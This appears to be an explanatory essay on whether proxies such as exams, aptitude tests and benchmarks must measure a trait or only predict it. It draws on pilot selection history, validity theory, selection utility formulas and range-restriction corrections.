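# Must a proxy measure a trait, or only predict it? Games, exams and benchmarks as stand-ins for ability

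## What a proxy is and what it means for one to be valid

A proxy is an observable score or task result that people use to stand for something harder to observe. Exam marks stand for what a pupil knows, aptitude tests for competence at a job the applicant has never done, and war games for skill at command. AI developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to stand for what a system can do. In psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with tests, psychologists call a proxy valid if it is a sound substitute. They have argued since before the Second World War over what validity should mean. Much of the argument is about whether a proxy must measure the ability itself or only predict some outcome dependably.

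### Choosing pilots before they have fought

An air force has to pick its fighter pilots before any of them has fought, and often before they have flown. About half of the people who apply to train as US Air Force pilots have no flying hours. Since 1993 the service has ranked applicants by their Pilot Candidate Selection Method score, which runs from 1 to 99. According to *Validation of the Pilot Candidate Selection Method (PCSM)* (Trent and Aguilar, 2020), the score combines part of a written officers' exam (reading instruments and tables, aviation facts, mathematics), a computer test, and points for hours already flown.

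The computer test looks much like a simple video game. Carretta (2005), in *Development and Validation of the Test of Basic Aviation Skills (TBAS)*, describes a candidate in a wooden booth with a joystick and rudder pedals. The candidate uses the joystick to keep crosshairs on a moving aeroplane and the pedals to keep a second aeroplane inside a box. At the same time, the candidate listens to a stream of letters and digits through headphones and must pull the trigger on hearing certain ones, such as 0, 3 or 6.

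The air force weights the parts of the score so that the total best predicts who will complete the primary phase of pilot training, in a trainer called the T-6. None of the parts involves air combat, and the air force does not check the score against air combat. The score predicts completion rather well. Trent and Aguilar looked at 6,911 trainees from 2007 to 2018 and found that 97.7% of those who had scored 90 or more completed the phase, while 63.2% of those who had scored under 10 dropped out.

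### The basic terms

A trait is the ability or quality that a proxy stands for, which in this case is skill as a combat pilot. (For an AI system, the usual word is capability.) A criterion is the outcome against which someone checks the proxy, here completing primary training. The trait and the criterion are different but easy to confuse. A predictor is a proxy used to forecast a criterion. Proxies can also be used in other ways. The boards that select pilots also look at university grades, which Trent and Aguilar call a proxy for overall cognitive ability, and a board member may care about that ability without having any one outcome in mind.

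A correlation is a number, written r, for how closely two sets of scores move together in a straight-line way. To compute it, take how far each person stands from the average on the test and on the criterion, multiply the two distances, and average the products over everyone. That average is the covariance. Then

r = covariance of test and criterion ÷ (standard deviation of test × standard deviation of criterion),

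where the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread. The result lies between −1 and 1, with 0 for no straight-line relation. When one of the two variables is a proxy and the other its criterion, psychologists call r a validity coefficient. For the pilot score and completion of training, Trent and Aguilar found r = .39 among 888 trainees; what a figure of that size is worth to the air force takes a separate calculation.

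A validity coefficient relates a test to a particular criterion, and the same test can have quite different coefficients for different criteria. Whether a test is valid therefore depends on what it is being used to predict. The air force also tried out a test in which candidates memorise, do sums, watch a display and listen for signals all at once. Pilots who advised on it generally agreed that these skills matter in the cockpit. The total score correlated only .07 with completing primary training, which was indistinguishable from chance in that sample, but .19 with trainees' daily flying grades in the same phase.

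Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not due to random error. In the written pilot exam, estimated reliability ranges from .79 for the questions on aviation facts to .91 for those on reading instruments, so random error accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in scores on the first set and a tenth on the second.

### Four kinds of validity

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what a publisher should find out about a test before selling it, and distinguished four types of validity. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, then made the scheme famous in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

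Predictive validity is the most familiar kind. The investigator gives the test, later measures the outcome it is meant to predict (the criterion), and computes the correlation between the two. The pilot score is one example, and the SAT, the American college entrance test, is another when someone checks it against later college grades.

To assess concurrent validity, an investigator collects test and criterion scores at about the same time, typically because the test is meant as a convenient substitute for something else. Cronbach and Meehl's example is a multiple-choice spelling test that replaces taking dictation. Because predictive and concurrent validity both rest on a correlation with an outside criterion, psychologists later grouped them as criterion validity.

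A tester can establish content validity without a correlation, by defining a universe of tasks and showing that the test is a fair sample from it. Few abilities cover a set of tasks as clearly defined as single-digit addition does. It has a hundred possible problems, so a teacher who draws twenty of them at random has a test of single-digit addition more or less by construction.

Construct validity applies to the remaining cases, where the tester wants to read the score as a measure of some quality but no criterion or universe of tasks fully defines that quality. A construct is a quality, such as anxiety, that a theorist postulates to explain behaviour. Cronbach and Meehl use an invented example to show when construct validity is needed. Suppose a test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester claims only that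 the test predicts sweating, there is nothing to report beyond the coefficient and a description of the study. It would make no sense for a critic to ask whether the score has another interpretation, because nobody has interpreted it.

Now suppose the tester says that the test measures proneness to anxiety. Now the critic has a point, because the test may instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat when they fail. One could check by threatening the students' money instead of their grades to see whether high scorers still sweat. One could also check whether their fraternity brothers consider them tense, whether electric shocks impair their thinking more than other students', and whether the scores are unrelated to career aims, as they should be if the test doesn't measure ambition. The case for the interpretation depends on how well all these results fit together with a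 theory of anxiety, and no single result is the criterion.

All four types of validation depend on people accepting something. Users of a predictive study must accept that the criterion is worth predicting, and users of a content study must accept the tester's list of tasks. Even construct validation needs people to mean roughly the same thing by the trait's name. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the other that it does not.

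In 1955, Cronbach and Meehl treated construct validity as one of four types of validity, and wrote that they were not recommending it over the other three. Later theorists merged the four into one, with construct validity at the centre.

### Blocks, horseshoes and loud voices

Cronbach and Meehl explain how the types differ by asking what the tester cares about. They remark that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test score may predict something the employer does care about. Any other task that predicted it equally well would do instead.

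The same box of blocks could serve other purposes. If the job consisted of stacking blocks, the test would be a work sample, and the employer would care about the stacking for its own sake. A psychologist who wanted to know about spatial reasoning would care only about the ability that supposedly shows up in both the stacking and the job. Each use would need different evidence to justify it, even though the test is the same.

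The online textbook chapter *Criterion validity* quotes a hypothetical case that the psychometricians Nunnally and Bernstein used in 1994 to show how far the predictive use can go. If accuracy at throwing horseshoes at a stake correlated highly with success in college, horseshoe pitching would be "a valid measure for ...". The correlation would be enough to establish that narrow claim, but it would not show that horseshoe pitching measures intelligence, diligence, or anything else about a student. *Criterion validity* calls the scenario silly and takes it as a warning never to rely on a correlation with a criterion as the only evidence for a test.

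The opposite of the horseshoes example is a test that measures exactly what its developers intend but is useless. Bandalos (2018), in the textbook chapter *Validity*, imagines an online extroversion test whose developers define an extrovert as someone who speaks in a loud voice, so the questions are about talking too loudly. The test measures extroversion by that definition, but a company that used it to hire telemarketers would probably be disappointed.

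### Two positions

On one view, a proxy only needs to predict well. The psychologist J. P. Guilford put this bluntly in 1946, writing that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates" (quoted in Bandalos). Anne Anastasi, another leading figure in testing, wrote in 1950 that to claim a test measures anything beyond its criterion is "pure speculation", though Cronbach and Meehl note that elsewhere in the same article she is more open to interpreting what tests measure.

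Hogan Assessments, a publisher of personality tests for employers, still holds this view. It argues that the purpose of assessment is to predict outcomes, so a measure of sales performance is valid if it predicts sales performance. It objects that nobody can check a test against the trait itself, because no one has found a brain structure that corresponds to any of the traits psychologists have proposed, whereas anyone can look up sales figures. Hogan has an interest in this conclusion because it sells predictions to employers, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. By this standard, the air force should ask whether high scorers complete their training, and does not need to establish which trait the test measures.

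The opposing position is that a proxy must measure the trait. Under an early textbook definition, which Bandalos traces to 1939, a valid test measures "what it is supposed to measure". Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity*, give a stricter version in which the attribute must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in scores.

People who hold this view can accept every correlation that the other side reports, but they object that a correlation doesn't establish what the score means. For example, the air force awards points for hours already flown, and those points alone correlate .23 with completing primary training. A candidate might have logged those hours out of keenness, because the family could pay for lessons, or because flying came easily and was fun. The correlation is the same whichever reason applies. The reason matters when someone wants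 to use the score for a purpose that nobody has studied. Cronbach and Meehl were thinking of counsellors, who have to forecast what a client will do in situations for which no correlation exists, and so must reason from some idea of what the client is like.

### Three meanings of "exact measure"

People who doubt a proxy often say it is not an exact measure of the trait. "Exact measure" can mean at least three things, and a proxy can be exact in one sense but not in the others.

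"Valid" can mean free of error, but no real test is perfectly reliable. Random error also hides part of the relation between two measures. *Criterion validity* gives an example in which a reading test and a simulated criterion correlate at .80 and have reliabilities of .77 and .86. Dividing .80 by the square root of .77 × .86 gives about .98, the correlation one would expect if neither score contained random error. But a score can be nearly free of error and still be unrelated to the trait. For example, a tape measure gives almost the same height every time, but height is a poor guide to courage.

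It can also mean identical in content, so that the test task is the same as the task of interest. A check flight with an instructor is about as close as a test of flying can get, because the pilot has to fly the aircraft. It may still be a noisy measure, because the grade depends partly on the weather and the instructor. Only combat itself would fully meet this requirement for a test of combat ability, so the requirement is useless to anyone who has to choose pilots beforehand.

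It can also mean being caused by the trait, which is what Borsboom and colleagues require. A proxy can meet this requirement without resembling the trait. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, people first judged temperature by touch. Heat makes the mercury in a thermometer expand, even though a rising column of mercury doesn't resemble the feeling of heat. The thermometer agreed with touch, gave different observers the same reading and fit the gas laws better than touch did. It eventually replaced touch, which people had first used to check it.

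The table-reading questions in the air force's written exam show that a proxy can meet one demand without meeting another. Their reliability is .88, so their scores are fairly close to free of error. They test how quickly someone can find entries in tables, which is at most a small part of what a fighter pilot does. The air force describes them as a measure of perceptual speed and accuracy, but neither their reliability nor their correlation with completing training can show whether differences in perceptual speed cause the differences in scores.

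## How much an imperfect predictor is worth

The air force can benefit from its table-reading questions without knowing what causes the scores. It has more applicants than places, and its alternative to an imperfect test is a worse test or a lottery. The case for prediction as the standard is that a selector in this position should ask how much better the chosen group will do than a random group would. The selector can work that out from the fraction of applicants accepted and the correlation between the test and the outcome.

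### From a correlation to a gain

Put the test score and the trait on the same scale, with the average applicant at 0 and one standard deviation equal to 1. On that scale, the best straight-line prediction of a person's trait level from a test score x is r times x. If r is .5, people who score 2 standard deviations above average on the test should average 1 standard deviation above average on the trait. Individuals will land above or below the prediction. But if the relation really is a straight line, these errors average out to zero at every score, and so they also average out over any group that someone picks by score. That leaves

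average trait level of those selected = r × average test score of those selected.

The average test score of those selected depends on what fraction the selector takes. If scores follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, their average, in standard deviations above the mean, equals the height of the curve at the cutoff divided by the fraction taken. To take the top 10%, the selector sets the cutoff at 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, where the curve's height is about .175. Dividing by .10 gives an average of about 1.75.

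A perfect test would therefore yield a group whose average is 1.75 standard deviations above the average applicant. A test with r = .5 would yield half of that, about 0.88, which is better than about 81% of the applicants. A test with r = .3 would yield about 0.53, which is better than about 70%.

The derivation holds for any quantity whose correlation with the score is r. In practice r is a validity coefficient, the correlation between the score and a criterion, so the gain is in that criterion.

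### Why squaring the correlation misleads

A selector who wants a good group gains in proportion to r, the test's correlation with the outcome. A test with r = .3 gives 30% of the gain that a perfect test would, whatever fraction of applicants the selector takes. People often judge a predictor by r squared instead, the share of the variation in the outcome that the straight-line prediction accounts for. This makes tests look weak, because r squared is only 25% for a test with r = .5 and 9% for one with r = .3. Those percentages measure how far the test reduces the squared error in guessing each person's level, rather than the gain from selection.

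Psychologists in the 1930s measured a test's "efficiency" as 1 − √(1 − r²), which gives even lower values. A test with r = .5 is 13% efficient, one with r = .2 is 2% efficient, and a test needs r = .87 to be half as efficient as a perfect one. Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, complained that such figures had made people needlessly pessimistic about hiring tests, whose validity coefficients usually ran from .20 to .50.

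Their alternative was to count successes. Suppose an employer considers half of its present staff satisfactory, and that applicants resemble the present staff. Without a test, half of the new recruits will be satisfactory too. Taylor and Russell worked out, for normally distributed scores, what share will be satisfactory if the employer takes only the best scorers:

| Validity coefficient | Best 10% taken | Best 30% taken | Best 50% taken |
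|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| .20 | 64% | 59% | 56% |
| .30 | 71% | 64% | 60% |
| .50 | 84% | 74% | 67% |
| .70 | 95% | 85% | 75% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A test rated at 13% on the old index raises the success rate from 50% to 84% when the employer takes one applicant in ten. Taking a smaller share of applicants can even make up for a poor test. Taylor and Russell point out that a test with r = .50 raises the success rate more for an employer who takes 20% of applicants than a perfect test does for one who takes 65%.

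The share of suitable applicants also matters. If only 5% are suitable and an employer hires the top 10% on a test with r = .50, 19% of the recruits will be suitable, nearly four times the rate without the test. Even a perfect test could only raise this to 50%, because there are twice as many places as suitable applicants. If 95% of applicants are suitable, no test can raise the share of suitable recruits by more than five percentage points.

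The pilot selection score correlated .39 with completing primary training, and the same reasoning gives a rough estimate of its worth. Suppose 20% of trainees would drop out if the air force admitted every applicant. If it admitted only the higher-scoring half, about 8% would.

### Putting a price on a test

A count of successes treats a barely adequate recruit and a brilliant one alike. In 1949 Brogden, a personnel psychologist, proposed a formula that turns a validity coefficient into money, and Cronbach and Gleser later added the cost of testing. Cabrera and Raju, in *Utility Analysis*, give the resulting Brogden–Cronbach–Gleser formula as

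gain = (number hired × SDy × r × average test score of those hired) − (number of applicants × cost of testing each).

SDy is the standard deviation of job performance measured in money, or roughly how much more a good worker is worth per year than an average one. The rest of the first bracket is the selection calculation above, multiplied by the number of people hired.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs that pay $40,000 a year, and testing costs $50 per applicant. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, put the standard deviation of job performance in dollars (SDy) at no less than 40% of salary, or $16,000 here. Compared with hiring at random, a test that correlates .3 with job performance then gains about $8,400 per recruit per year, or $840,000 for all 100, against a one-time testing cost of $50,000. With figures like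 these, a cheap test pays for itself even at correlations that would look negligible when squared.

The formula also shows that a less predictive test can be more valuable to introduce than a more predictive one. In an example from Cabrera and Raju, an employer hires 40% of applicants. A test with r = .25 is worth $7,243 per recruit in a job where SDy is $30,000, while a test with r = .65 is worth only $3,139 in a job where SDy is $5,000. On an assembly line, good and bad workers have to keep much the same pace, so an employer gains little by testing applicants.

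SDy is the weak point of the calculation. A common method is to ask supervisors what a worker at the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles is worth in dollars, and their answers vary widely. The formula also assumes that the best scorers accept the job, but they sometimes go elsewhere. The simple version leaves out taxes, the extra costs that come with extra output, and the discounting of future gains, all of which would reduce the estimated gain. Cabrera and Raju report that managers have resisted the approach. Doubts about the dollar figure don't affect the point that matters here, because the formula multiplies by r whatever SDy is.

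Schmidt and Hunter conclude that predictive validity is the most important property of a hiring test. Their formula for a test's value has no term for what the test measures, so a horseshoe-pitching score with the same validity and cost would be worth just as much.

### How well hiring tests predict

Schmidt and Hunter also produced the best-known estimates of r for hiring. They used meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, to compare 19 ways of choosing staff. The measure of job performance was usually a supervisor's rating. Work samples, in which applicants do a piece of the job, had the highest r, at .54. Tests of general mental ability and structured interviews were each at .51, and handwriting analysis was at .02.

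The observed correlations were much lower. The .51 for mental ability came from Hunter's analysis of an aptitude test battery that the US Employment Service had tried out on people in hundreds of jobs. The average observed correlation was .28. Hunter corrected this for random error in the supervisors' ratings, assuming a reliability of .60, and got .36. Hunter then raised that figure by 42%, to .51, to correct for range restriction, which usually lowers a correlation when researchers can study only people an employer has already selected.

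Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, accepted the correction for error in the ratings but rejected the one for range restriction. In most such studies, researchers tested people who already had the job and whom employers had hired on some other basis, such as an interview. Hiring by interview narrows the spread of ability scores only to the extent that interview results and ability go together. The highest correlations between different hiring methods that Sackett and colleagues could find were about .50, and a correction as large as Hunter's would require .80 or more. They therefore removed the correction wherever they saw no sound basis for it, and for some methods they also brought in newer data:

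| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 |
| Job knowledge tests | .48 | .40 |
| Work samples | .54 | .33 |
| Mental ability tests | .51 | .31 |
| Integrity tests | .41 | .31 |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 |

These are averages, and the validity of some predictors varies a lot between settings. The estimated validities for structured interviews have a standard deviation of .19, so an employer who designs a new interview can't assume its validity will be .42.

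Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, strongly objected to the revision. They argued that it relied on reasoning about how much range restriction there ought to be, even though data were available. The test battery's manual reports the spread of scores in every sample, and Hunter had found that spread to be much narrower than in the working population, whatever the cause. Ones and Viswesvaran also argued that omitting a needed correction for the sake of caution biases the estimate, and that employers who act on that estimate may replace a good test with fashionable ones that have little evidence behind them.

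Hunter had estimated that scores were about 50% more spread out among applicants than among the workers in each study. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis on a newer set of studies of the same battery, covering about 38,000 people, and found a difference of 6%. Two other researchers had gone back to the technical reports behind Hunter's older data. Their figures imply a difference of about 16%, after allowing for the fact that applicants for any one job are more alike than the whole workforce.

 

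Even under the most generous assumptions Sackett and colleagues tried, the estimate for mental ability rose only from .31 to .36. The critics have a better case against the ranking of methods. Bobko, Roth and colleagues object in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* (2025) that the revised list mixes corrected and uncorrected figures, so a gap between two methods may only reflect how Sackett and colleagues treated them. The dispute was still going on in September 2025, when Ones, Viswesvaran and others published *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

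Part of the fall may be real. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), a meta-analysis of 153 samples from this century, found an average observed correlation of .16 between mental ability and job performance, or .22 after corrections. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, found a steep decline across four waves of data. They attribute it to employers now asking for degrees, which makes the applicants for a given job more alike in ability than they used to be. If so, Hunter's figure could have been more accurate for its own time than it is for hiring today.

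An employer would gain from using an ability test on every estimate of its validity, so the dispute is about how much. According to Schmidt and Hunter, employers typically take between 30% and 70% of applicants. An employer that takes 30%, with SDy at $16,000, would gain about $9,500 per recruit per year if r is .51, $5,700 if it is .31 and $4,100 if it is .22.

### Adding another predictor

A selector can also combine several weak predictors. Incremental validity is the improvement in prediction that a new proxy brings over the ones already in use. For two predictors with validity coefficients r₁ and r₂, and a correlation of r₁₂ with each other, the best weighted sum has a correlation R with the criterion, where

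R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 r₁ r₂ r₁₂) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²).

In Schmidt and Hunter's figures, integrity tests predict job performance less well than work samples do (.41 against .54), but they add more to a test of mental ability because they are unrelated to it. Adding an integrity test to an ability test raises the correlation with job performance from .51 to .65. Adding a work sample raises it only to .63, because work samples correlate .38 with ability, so the ability test already predicts some of what they predict. An unstructured interview overlaps with ability just as much but predicts performance less well (.38), and adding one raises the correlation only to .55.

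A set of tests with little in common is better for prediction than the closely agreeing tests one would choose to measure a single trait. In his lecture slides for *Psychology 405* (2025), Revelle describes a post-war study of trainee clinical psychologists in which measures of ability, interests and temperament each correlated only about .2 to .25 with later success, but together reached .4 to .5. Four predictors that each correlated .25 with success, and not at all with one another, would together reach exactly .5.

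Incremental validity can also show that a respectable test is unnecessary. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) recalculated the best combinations of six hiring methods after the downward revision. Combinations without the mental ability test generally predicted as well, or nearly as well, as those with it.

### Predictions about one person

The results so far concern group averages. For a single applicant, the errors around the prediction have a spread of √(1 − r²) standard deviations, the quantity used in the pessimistic index that Taylor and Russell disliked. At r = .5 the spread is .87, so knowing a person's score reduces the uncertainty about their trait level by only 13%.

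If an applicant scores 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on a test that correlates with the trait at r = .5, the best guess for the trait is 0.88 standard deviations above the mean. But 95% of such applicants fall between about −0.8 and 2.6 on the trait, a range from the 21st percentile to above the 99th, and about one in six is below average. Of two applicants picked at random, the one with the higher score is also higher on the trait two times in three, or three times in five at r = .3.

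An employer who hires hundreds can tolerate such errors because they average out. The averaging doesn't help a rejected applicant, or a patient or defendant whose future is predicted from a test. Taylor and Russell were right that the efficiency index understates the value of a test used to fill many places, but the index fairly describes how much we can learn about one person from the same test.

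### The top scorer is seldom the best

The gap between how well a test predicts for groups and for individuals is widest at the extreme. Among 1,000 applicants, the highest test score will be about 3.24 standard deviations above average. With r = .5, the top scorer's expected trait level is half that, 1.62, and about fifty of the thousand will be higher. The applicant who is highest on the trait should be at about 3.24.

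If test scores and the trait are both normally distributed, the top scorer is also the best on the trait only about 4 or 5% of the time, though that is still more than forty times the chance for a random pick. A selector who wants the single best person should therefore use the test to draw up a long shortlist. It would need roughly the top fifty scorers to have an even chance of including that person, and roughly the top three hundred to have a 90% chance.

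An extreme score usually takes both a high level of the trait and a lot of something else that raises scores, such as luck, practice or a knack for that kind of test. Far more people have a high level of the trait than an exceptional one, so some of the former will have enough of these other advantages to score highest.

### Correlations do not chain

People often defend a proxy in two steps: the test predicts training results, training results predict performance on the job, and therefore the test predicts performance on the job. The conclusion does not follow, even when both correlations are high. If A correlates with B and B with C, the correlation between A and C can lie anywhere in the range

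r(AB) × r(BC) ± √[(1 − r(AB)²) × (1 − r(BC)²)].

With both correlations at .7, this is .49 ± .51, or from −.02 to 1.

Suppose that skill with the controls (A) and tactical judgement (C) are unrelated, and that a course grade (B) adds them together with equal weight. Each skill then correlates .71 with the grade, but a test of skill with the controls doesn't predict tactical judgement. A and C must have a positive correlation only if the squares of their correlations with B add up to more than 1. If both of those correlations are .9, the correlation between A and C is between .62 and 1.

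The pilot selection score, at .39, is well short of that. Even if completing primary training correlated .8 with combat skill, the score's correlation with combat skill could be anything from −.24 to .86. Multiplying .39 by .8 gives .31, but that is the right answer only if the score is related to combat skill solely through training. To find out, someone would have to compare the scores with combat skill directly, or have a theory of why the score predicts training.

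## Why a proxy's accuracy depends on who is tested

Comparing test scores with an outcome shows only how well the test predicts that outcome among the people compared. In the Second World War, psychologists in the US Army Air Forces found that one aptitude score had a validity coefficient of .64 among all applicants for pilot training, but .18 among those who met the service's later entry standard. Much of the gap follows mathematically from limiting the group to those who met the standard, and the same effect occurs in any organisation that checks a test on people it has already used the test to choose.

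### Range restriction

Suppose a test correlates .50 with job performance among everyone who applies for a job. If an employer hires the top-scoring half and compares their test scores with their performance a year later, it will find a correlation of about .33. The test still predicts performance just as well among all applicants, but the employer's comparison leaves out the low scorers, whose poor performance would have been a large part of the evidence.

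A correlation depends on how much of the variation in the outcome goes with the test score and how much is scatter around the prediction. Hiring by test score narrows the spread of scores but leaves the scatter as large as before, so the scatter makes up more of the variation that remains. This is how range restriction lowers a correlation. For normally distributed scores, the effect is as follows:

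| Correlation among all applicants | Among the top 50% | Among the top 30% | Among the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | .19 | .16 | .13 |
| .50 | .33 | .28 | .23 |
| .70 | .51 | .45 | .37 |

The choice of sample can also inflate a correlation. If an investigator studies only the top and bottom 10% of scorers, a correlation of .50 will rise to .72, because scores vary more in the sample than in the population.

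### Correcting for selection

The statistician Karl Pearson published a correction in 1903. It relies on the slope of the line that predicts the outcome from the test score and on the scatter around that line, both of which stay the same when an employer selects by score.

Call the slope b and the variance of the scatter e². Let S be the standard deviation of scores among all applicants and s the standard deviation among those selected. Among all applicants, the score accounts for b²S² of the variance in the outcome and the scatter for e². If R is the correlation among all applicants, then

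R² ÷ (1 − R²) = b²S² ÷ e².

The same holds among those selected, with their correlation r in place of R and s in place of S. Dividing one equation by the other removes b and e, which nobody needs to know, and solving for R gives

R = r × (S/s) ÷ √[1 − r² + r² × (S/s)²].

The employer who hired the top half found r = .33. Taking the top half of a normal distribution cuts the standard deviation to about 0.6 of its original value, so S/s is 1.67. The formula gives the correlation among all applicants as .55 ÷ √(1 − .109 + .303) = .55 ÷ 1.09 = .50.

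This version applies only if the employer chose people on the test itself. Taking the top 30% on a test cuts the spread of their test scores by 49%, while taking the top 30% on an interview that correlates .50 with the test cuts it by only 10%. Sackett and colleagues objected to Hunter's large correction for hiring tests on these grounds.

Thorndike (1947), in *Problems and Techniques*, reports the correction's effect in 20 wartime classes in primary pilot training, about 137,000 men in all. The median correlation between aptitude score and passing was .41 before correction and .52 after. For trainee navigators, it rose from .43 to .61.

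The employer cannot check the formula's assumptions on its own staff, because it has no data on how rejected applicants would have performed. The line might bend at low scores, or the scatter might be wider there. The correction also assumes that instructors fail trainees for the same reasons however able the class is. But as the entrants improved, the schools remained under pressure to fail a standard proportion, and Thorndike suspected that things other than proficiency increasingly decided who failed.

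### A thousand applicants sent to fly

By 1943 the Army Air Forces were choosing pilots in two steps. Applicants first took a written screening test, the Qualifying Examination. Those who passed took more tests, some on paper and some on apparatus, and psychologists combined the results into a pilot aptitude score from 1 to 9, called a stanine.

The stanine seemed to predict well who would fail flight training. *The Aviation Psychology Program in the Army Air Forces* (Flanagan, 1948) reports that in early classes, 3.7% of about a thousand men with a stanine of 9 failed primary training for poor flying, against 69% of 314 men with a stanine of 1. But the service was admitting fewer and fewer low scorers, so there was less and less new evidence about them.

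In May 1943 the head of the psychological branch proposed admitting a large group of applicants whatever their scores. Some Regular Army officers thought it unwise to run a study that might reveal serious defects in procedures the service had accepted. Others said such research should wait for peacetime. The service still approved the plan that June. DuBois (1947), in *The Classification Program*, writes that two of the reasons for the plan were that real failures would persuade laymen better than calculated ones and that statisticians ought to check the assumptions behind their corrections.

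About 40 recruiting boards across the country signed up men aged 18 to 27 who passed the physical examination, no matter how badly they did on the Qualifying Examination. The recruits knew they were skipping the usual college course, but DuBois saw no sign that they knew how else they differed from other cadets. They trained alongside ordinary cadets, and their service records omitted the stanine, so instructors could not fail a man because his low score had led them to expect it.

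The boards recruited 1,311 men, and 1,143 of them began preflight school. Flanagan found that losing the other 168 barely changed the group's average test scores. About 42% of the recruits had failed the Qualifying Examination and would not normally have continued.

Only 265 of the 1,143 earned their wings. (Flanagan gives the totals and the figures for the lowest and highest bands, and the middle row follows by subtraction.)

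| Pilot stanine | Entered training | Graduated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 442 | 16 | 4% |
| 4–6 | 502 | 136 | 27% |
| 7–9 | 199 | 113 | 57% |
| All | 1,143 | 265 | 23% |

Nobody with a stanine of 1 graduated. Excluding men who left for medical or administrative reasons, the stanine correlated .66 with success over all of training. This is a biserial correlation, which estimates what the correlation would be if instructors had graded flying ability on a continuous scale instead of passing or failing each man. The ordinary correlation with passing or failing would be about .49. The best single predictor was a written test of general information about flying, ahead of all the apparatus tests.

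According to the Army Air Forces' *Stanines*, an illustrated summary of the programme, by November 1944 applicants had to pass the Qualifying Examination and have a stanine of at least 7. At the graduation rates in the experiment, the service would have had to train about 430 unselected men to get 100 pilots, but only about 175 men with stanines of 7 or more. But it would have had to test about a thousand applicants to find those 175, and a minimum stanine of 7 would have turned away 152 of the 265 men who graduated.

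A psychologist spent about three months studying the 31 men for whom the stanine had been most wrong: 15 who failed with an 8 or 9, and 16 who graduated with a 2 or 3. The psychologist attributed these results largely to motivation, emotional maturity and the quality of instruction. But a half-hour interview meant to detect such qualities had failed to do so. Interviewers had rated four of the men who graduated as unsatisfactory, and only one of those who failed. Flanagan reports that the case studies suggested no new test that would have predicted these men's results.

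### The same scores among qualified men

The experiment included men of every level, so Thorndike could work out what the psychologists would have seen if the service had applied its late-war entry standard. Of 1,036 men, 136 met that standard. The table gives the correlation of several tests with success in training. The figures for the whole group match those DuBois gives for success up to the end of primary training.

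| Test | All 1,036 men | 136 qualified men |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot stanine | .64 | .18 |
| General information | .46 | .20 |
| Instrument comprehension | .45 | .27 |
| Mechanical principles | .44 | .03 |
| Complex coordination | .40 | −.03 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | .27 | .18 |
| Finger dexterity | .18 | .00 |

The results for the whole group favored the mechanical test over the arithmetic one, but a psychologist who saw only the qualified men's results might have dropped the mechanical test and kept the arithmetic one. The results differed partly because the stanine was a weighted total, so a man who was weak at mechanical principles could reach 7 only by doing well on other tests. Among the men who got in, low mechanical scores therefore tended to go with high scores on other tests that also predicted success, which hid the value of the mechanical test.

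Range restriction explains most of the fall in the stanine's own correlation, though perhaps not all. If stanines were normally distributed and the service took the top 13%, Pearson's formula would predict a drop from .64 to about .34. The observed .18 is lower, but with only 136 men the difference could easily be due to chance.

Milder selection lowered the correlation much less. Among the men who had passed the Qualifying Examination, whatever their stanine, it was about .59. This is the fairest figure to compare with the .52 that Thorndike obtained by correcting the results of ordinary classes, because nearly all the men in those classes had also passed the examination. The comparison is rough, since the experiment also counted failures in preflight school, but it suggests that the corrected figure was slightly too low.

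The correlations of .64 and .18 are both right, but for different decisions. The service was deciding whom to admit from a pool of applicants, and the gain from selection is proportional to the correlation in that pool. Using .18 would have understated the stanine's value by more than two-thirds. But a commander choosing the best from a group of men who had all scored 7 or more would have got little help from the stanine. Wartime follow-ups in combat have the same problem, because they could include only men who had passed every earlier round of selection.

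### When the relation itself changes

Range restriction can lower a correlation even when the relationship between the test and the outcome is unchanged. Sometimes that relationship also changes because the people or their training are different.

DuBois reports that the stanine also predicted success well in two classes of women training as Women Airforce Service Pilots, with a correlation of over .50. It did well among West Point cadets too, although their scores were higher than average. In that group, the version for fighter pilots correlated .50 with passing primary training.

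The stanine predicted success much less accurately in a class that the service rushed through training in 1942 to produce flying instructors. It worked about as well as usual among men who had flown before, but had almost no relation to success among those who had not. Nobody in the inexperienced group had a stanine below 5, so range restriction partly explains the weak relation. DuBois suspects that the unusual training also weakened it, since almost half of that group failed.

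Among Black trainees, whom the service trained at Tuskegee, Alabama, the stanine's correlation with success was clearly lower than among white trainees in the same classes. Several of the individual tests also differed significantly between the two groups in how well they predicted success. By reweighting the tests, the psychologists could get a correlation of .42 for the Tuskegee group, but DuBois expected it to shrink in a new sample because they had fitted the weights to a small one. We can't tell from these figures why prediction was worse. The tests may have measured something different in the two groups, or success at Tuskegee may have depended on different things, since a different school decided who passed.

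### Equal measurement and equal prediction

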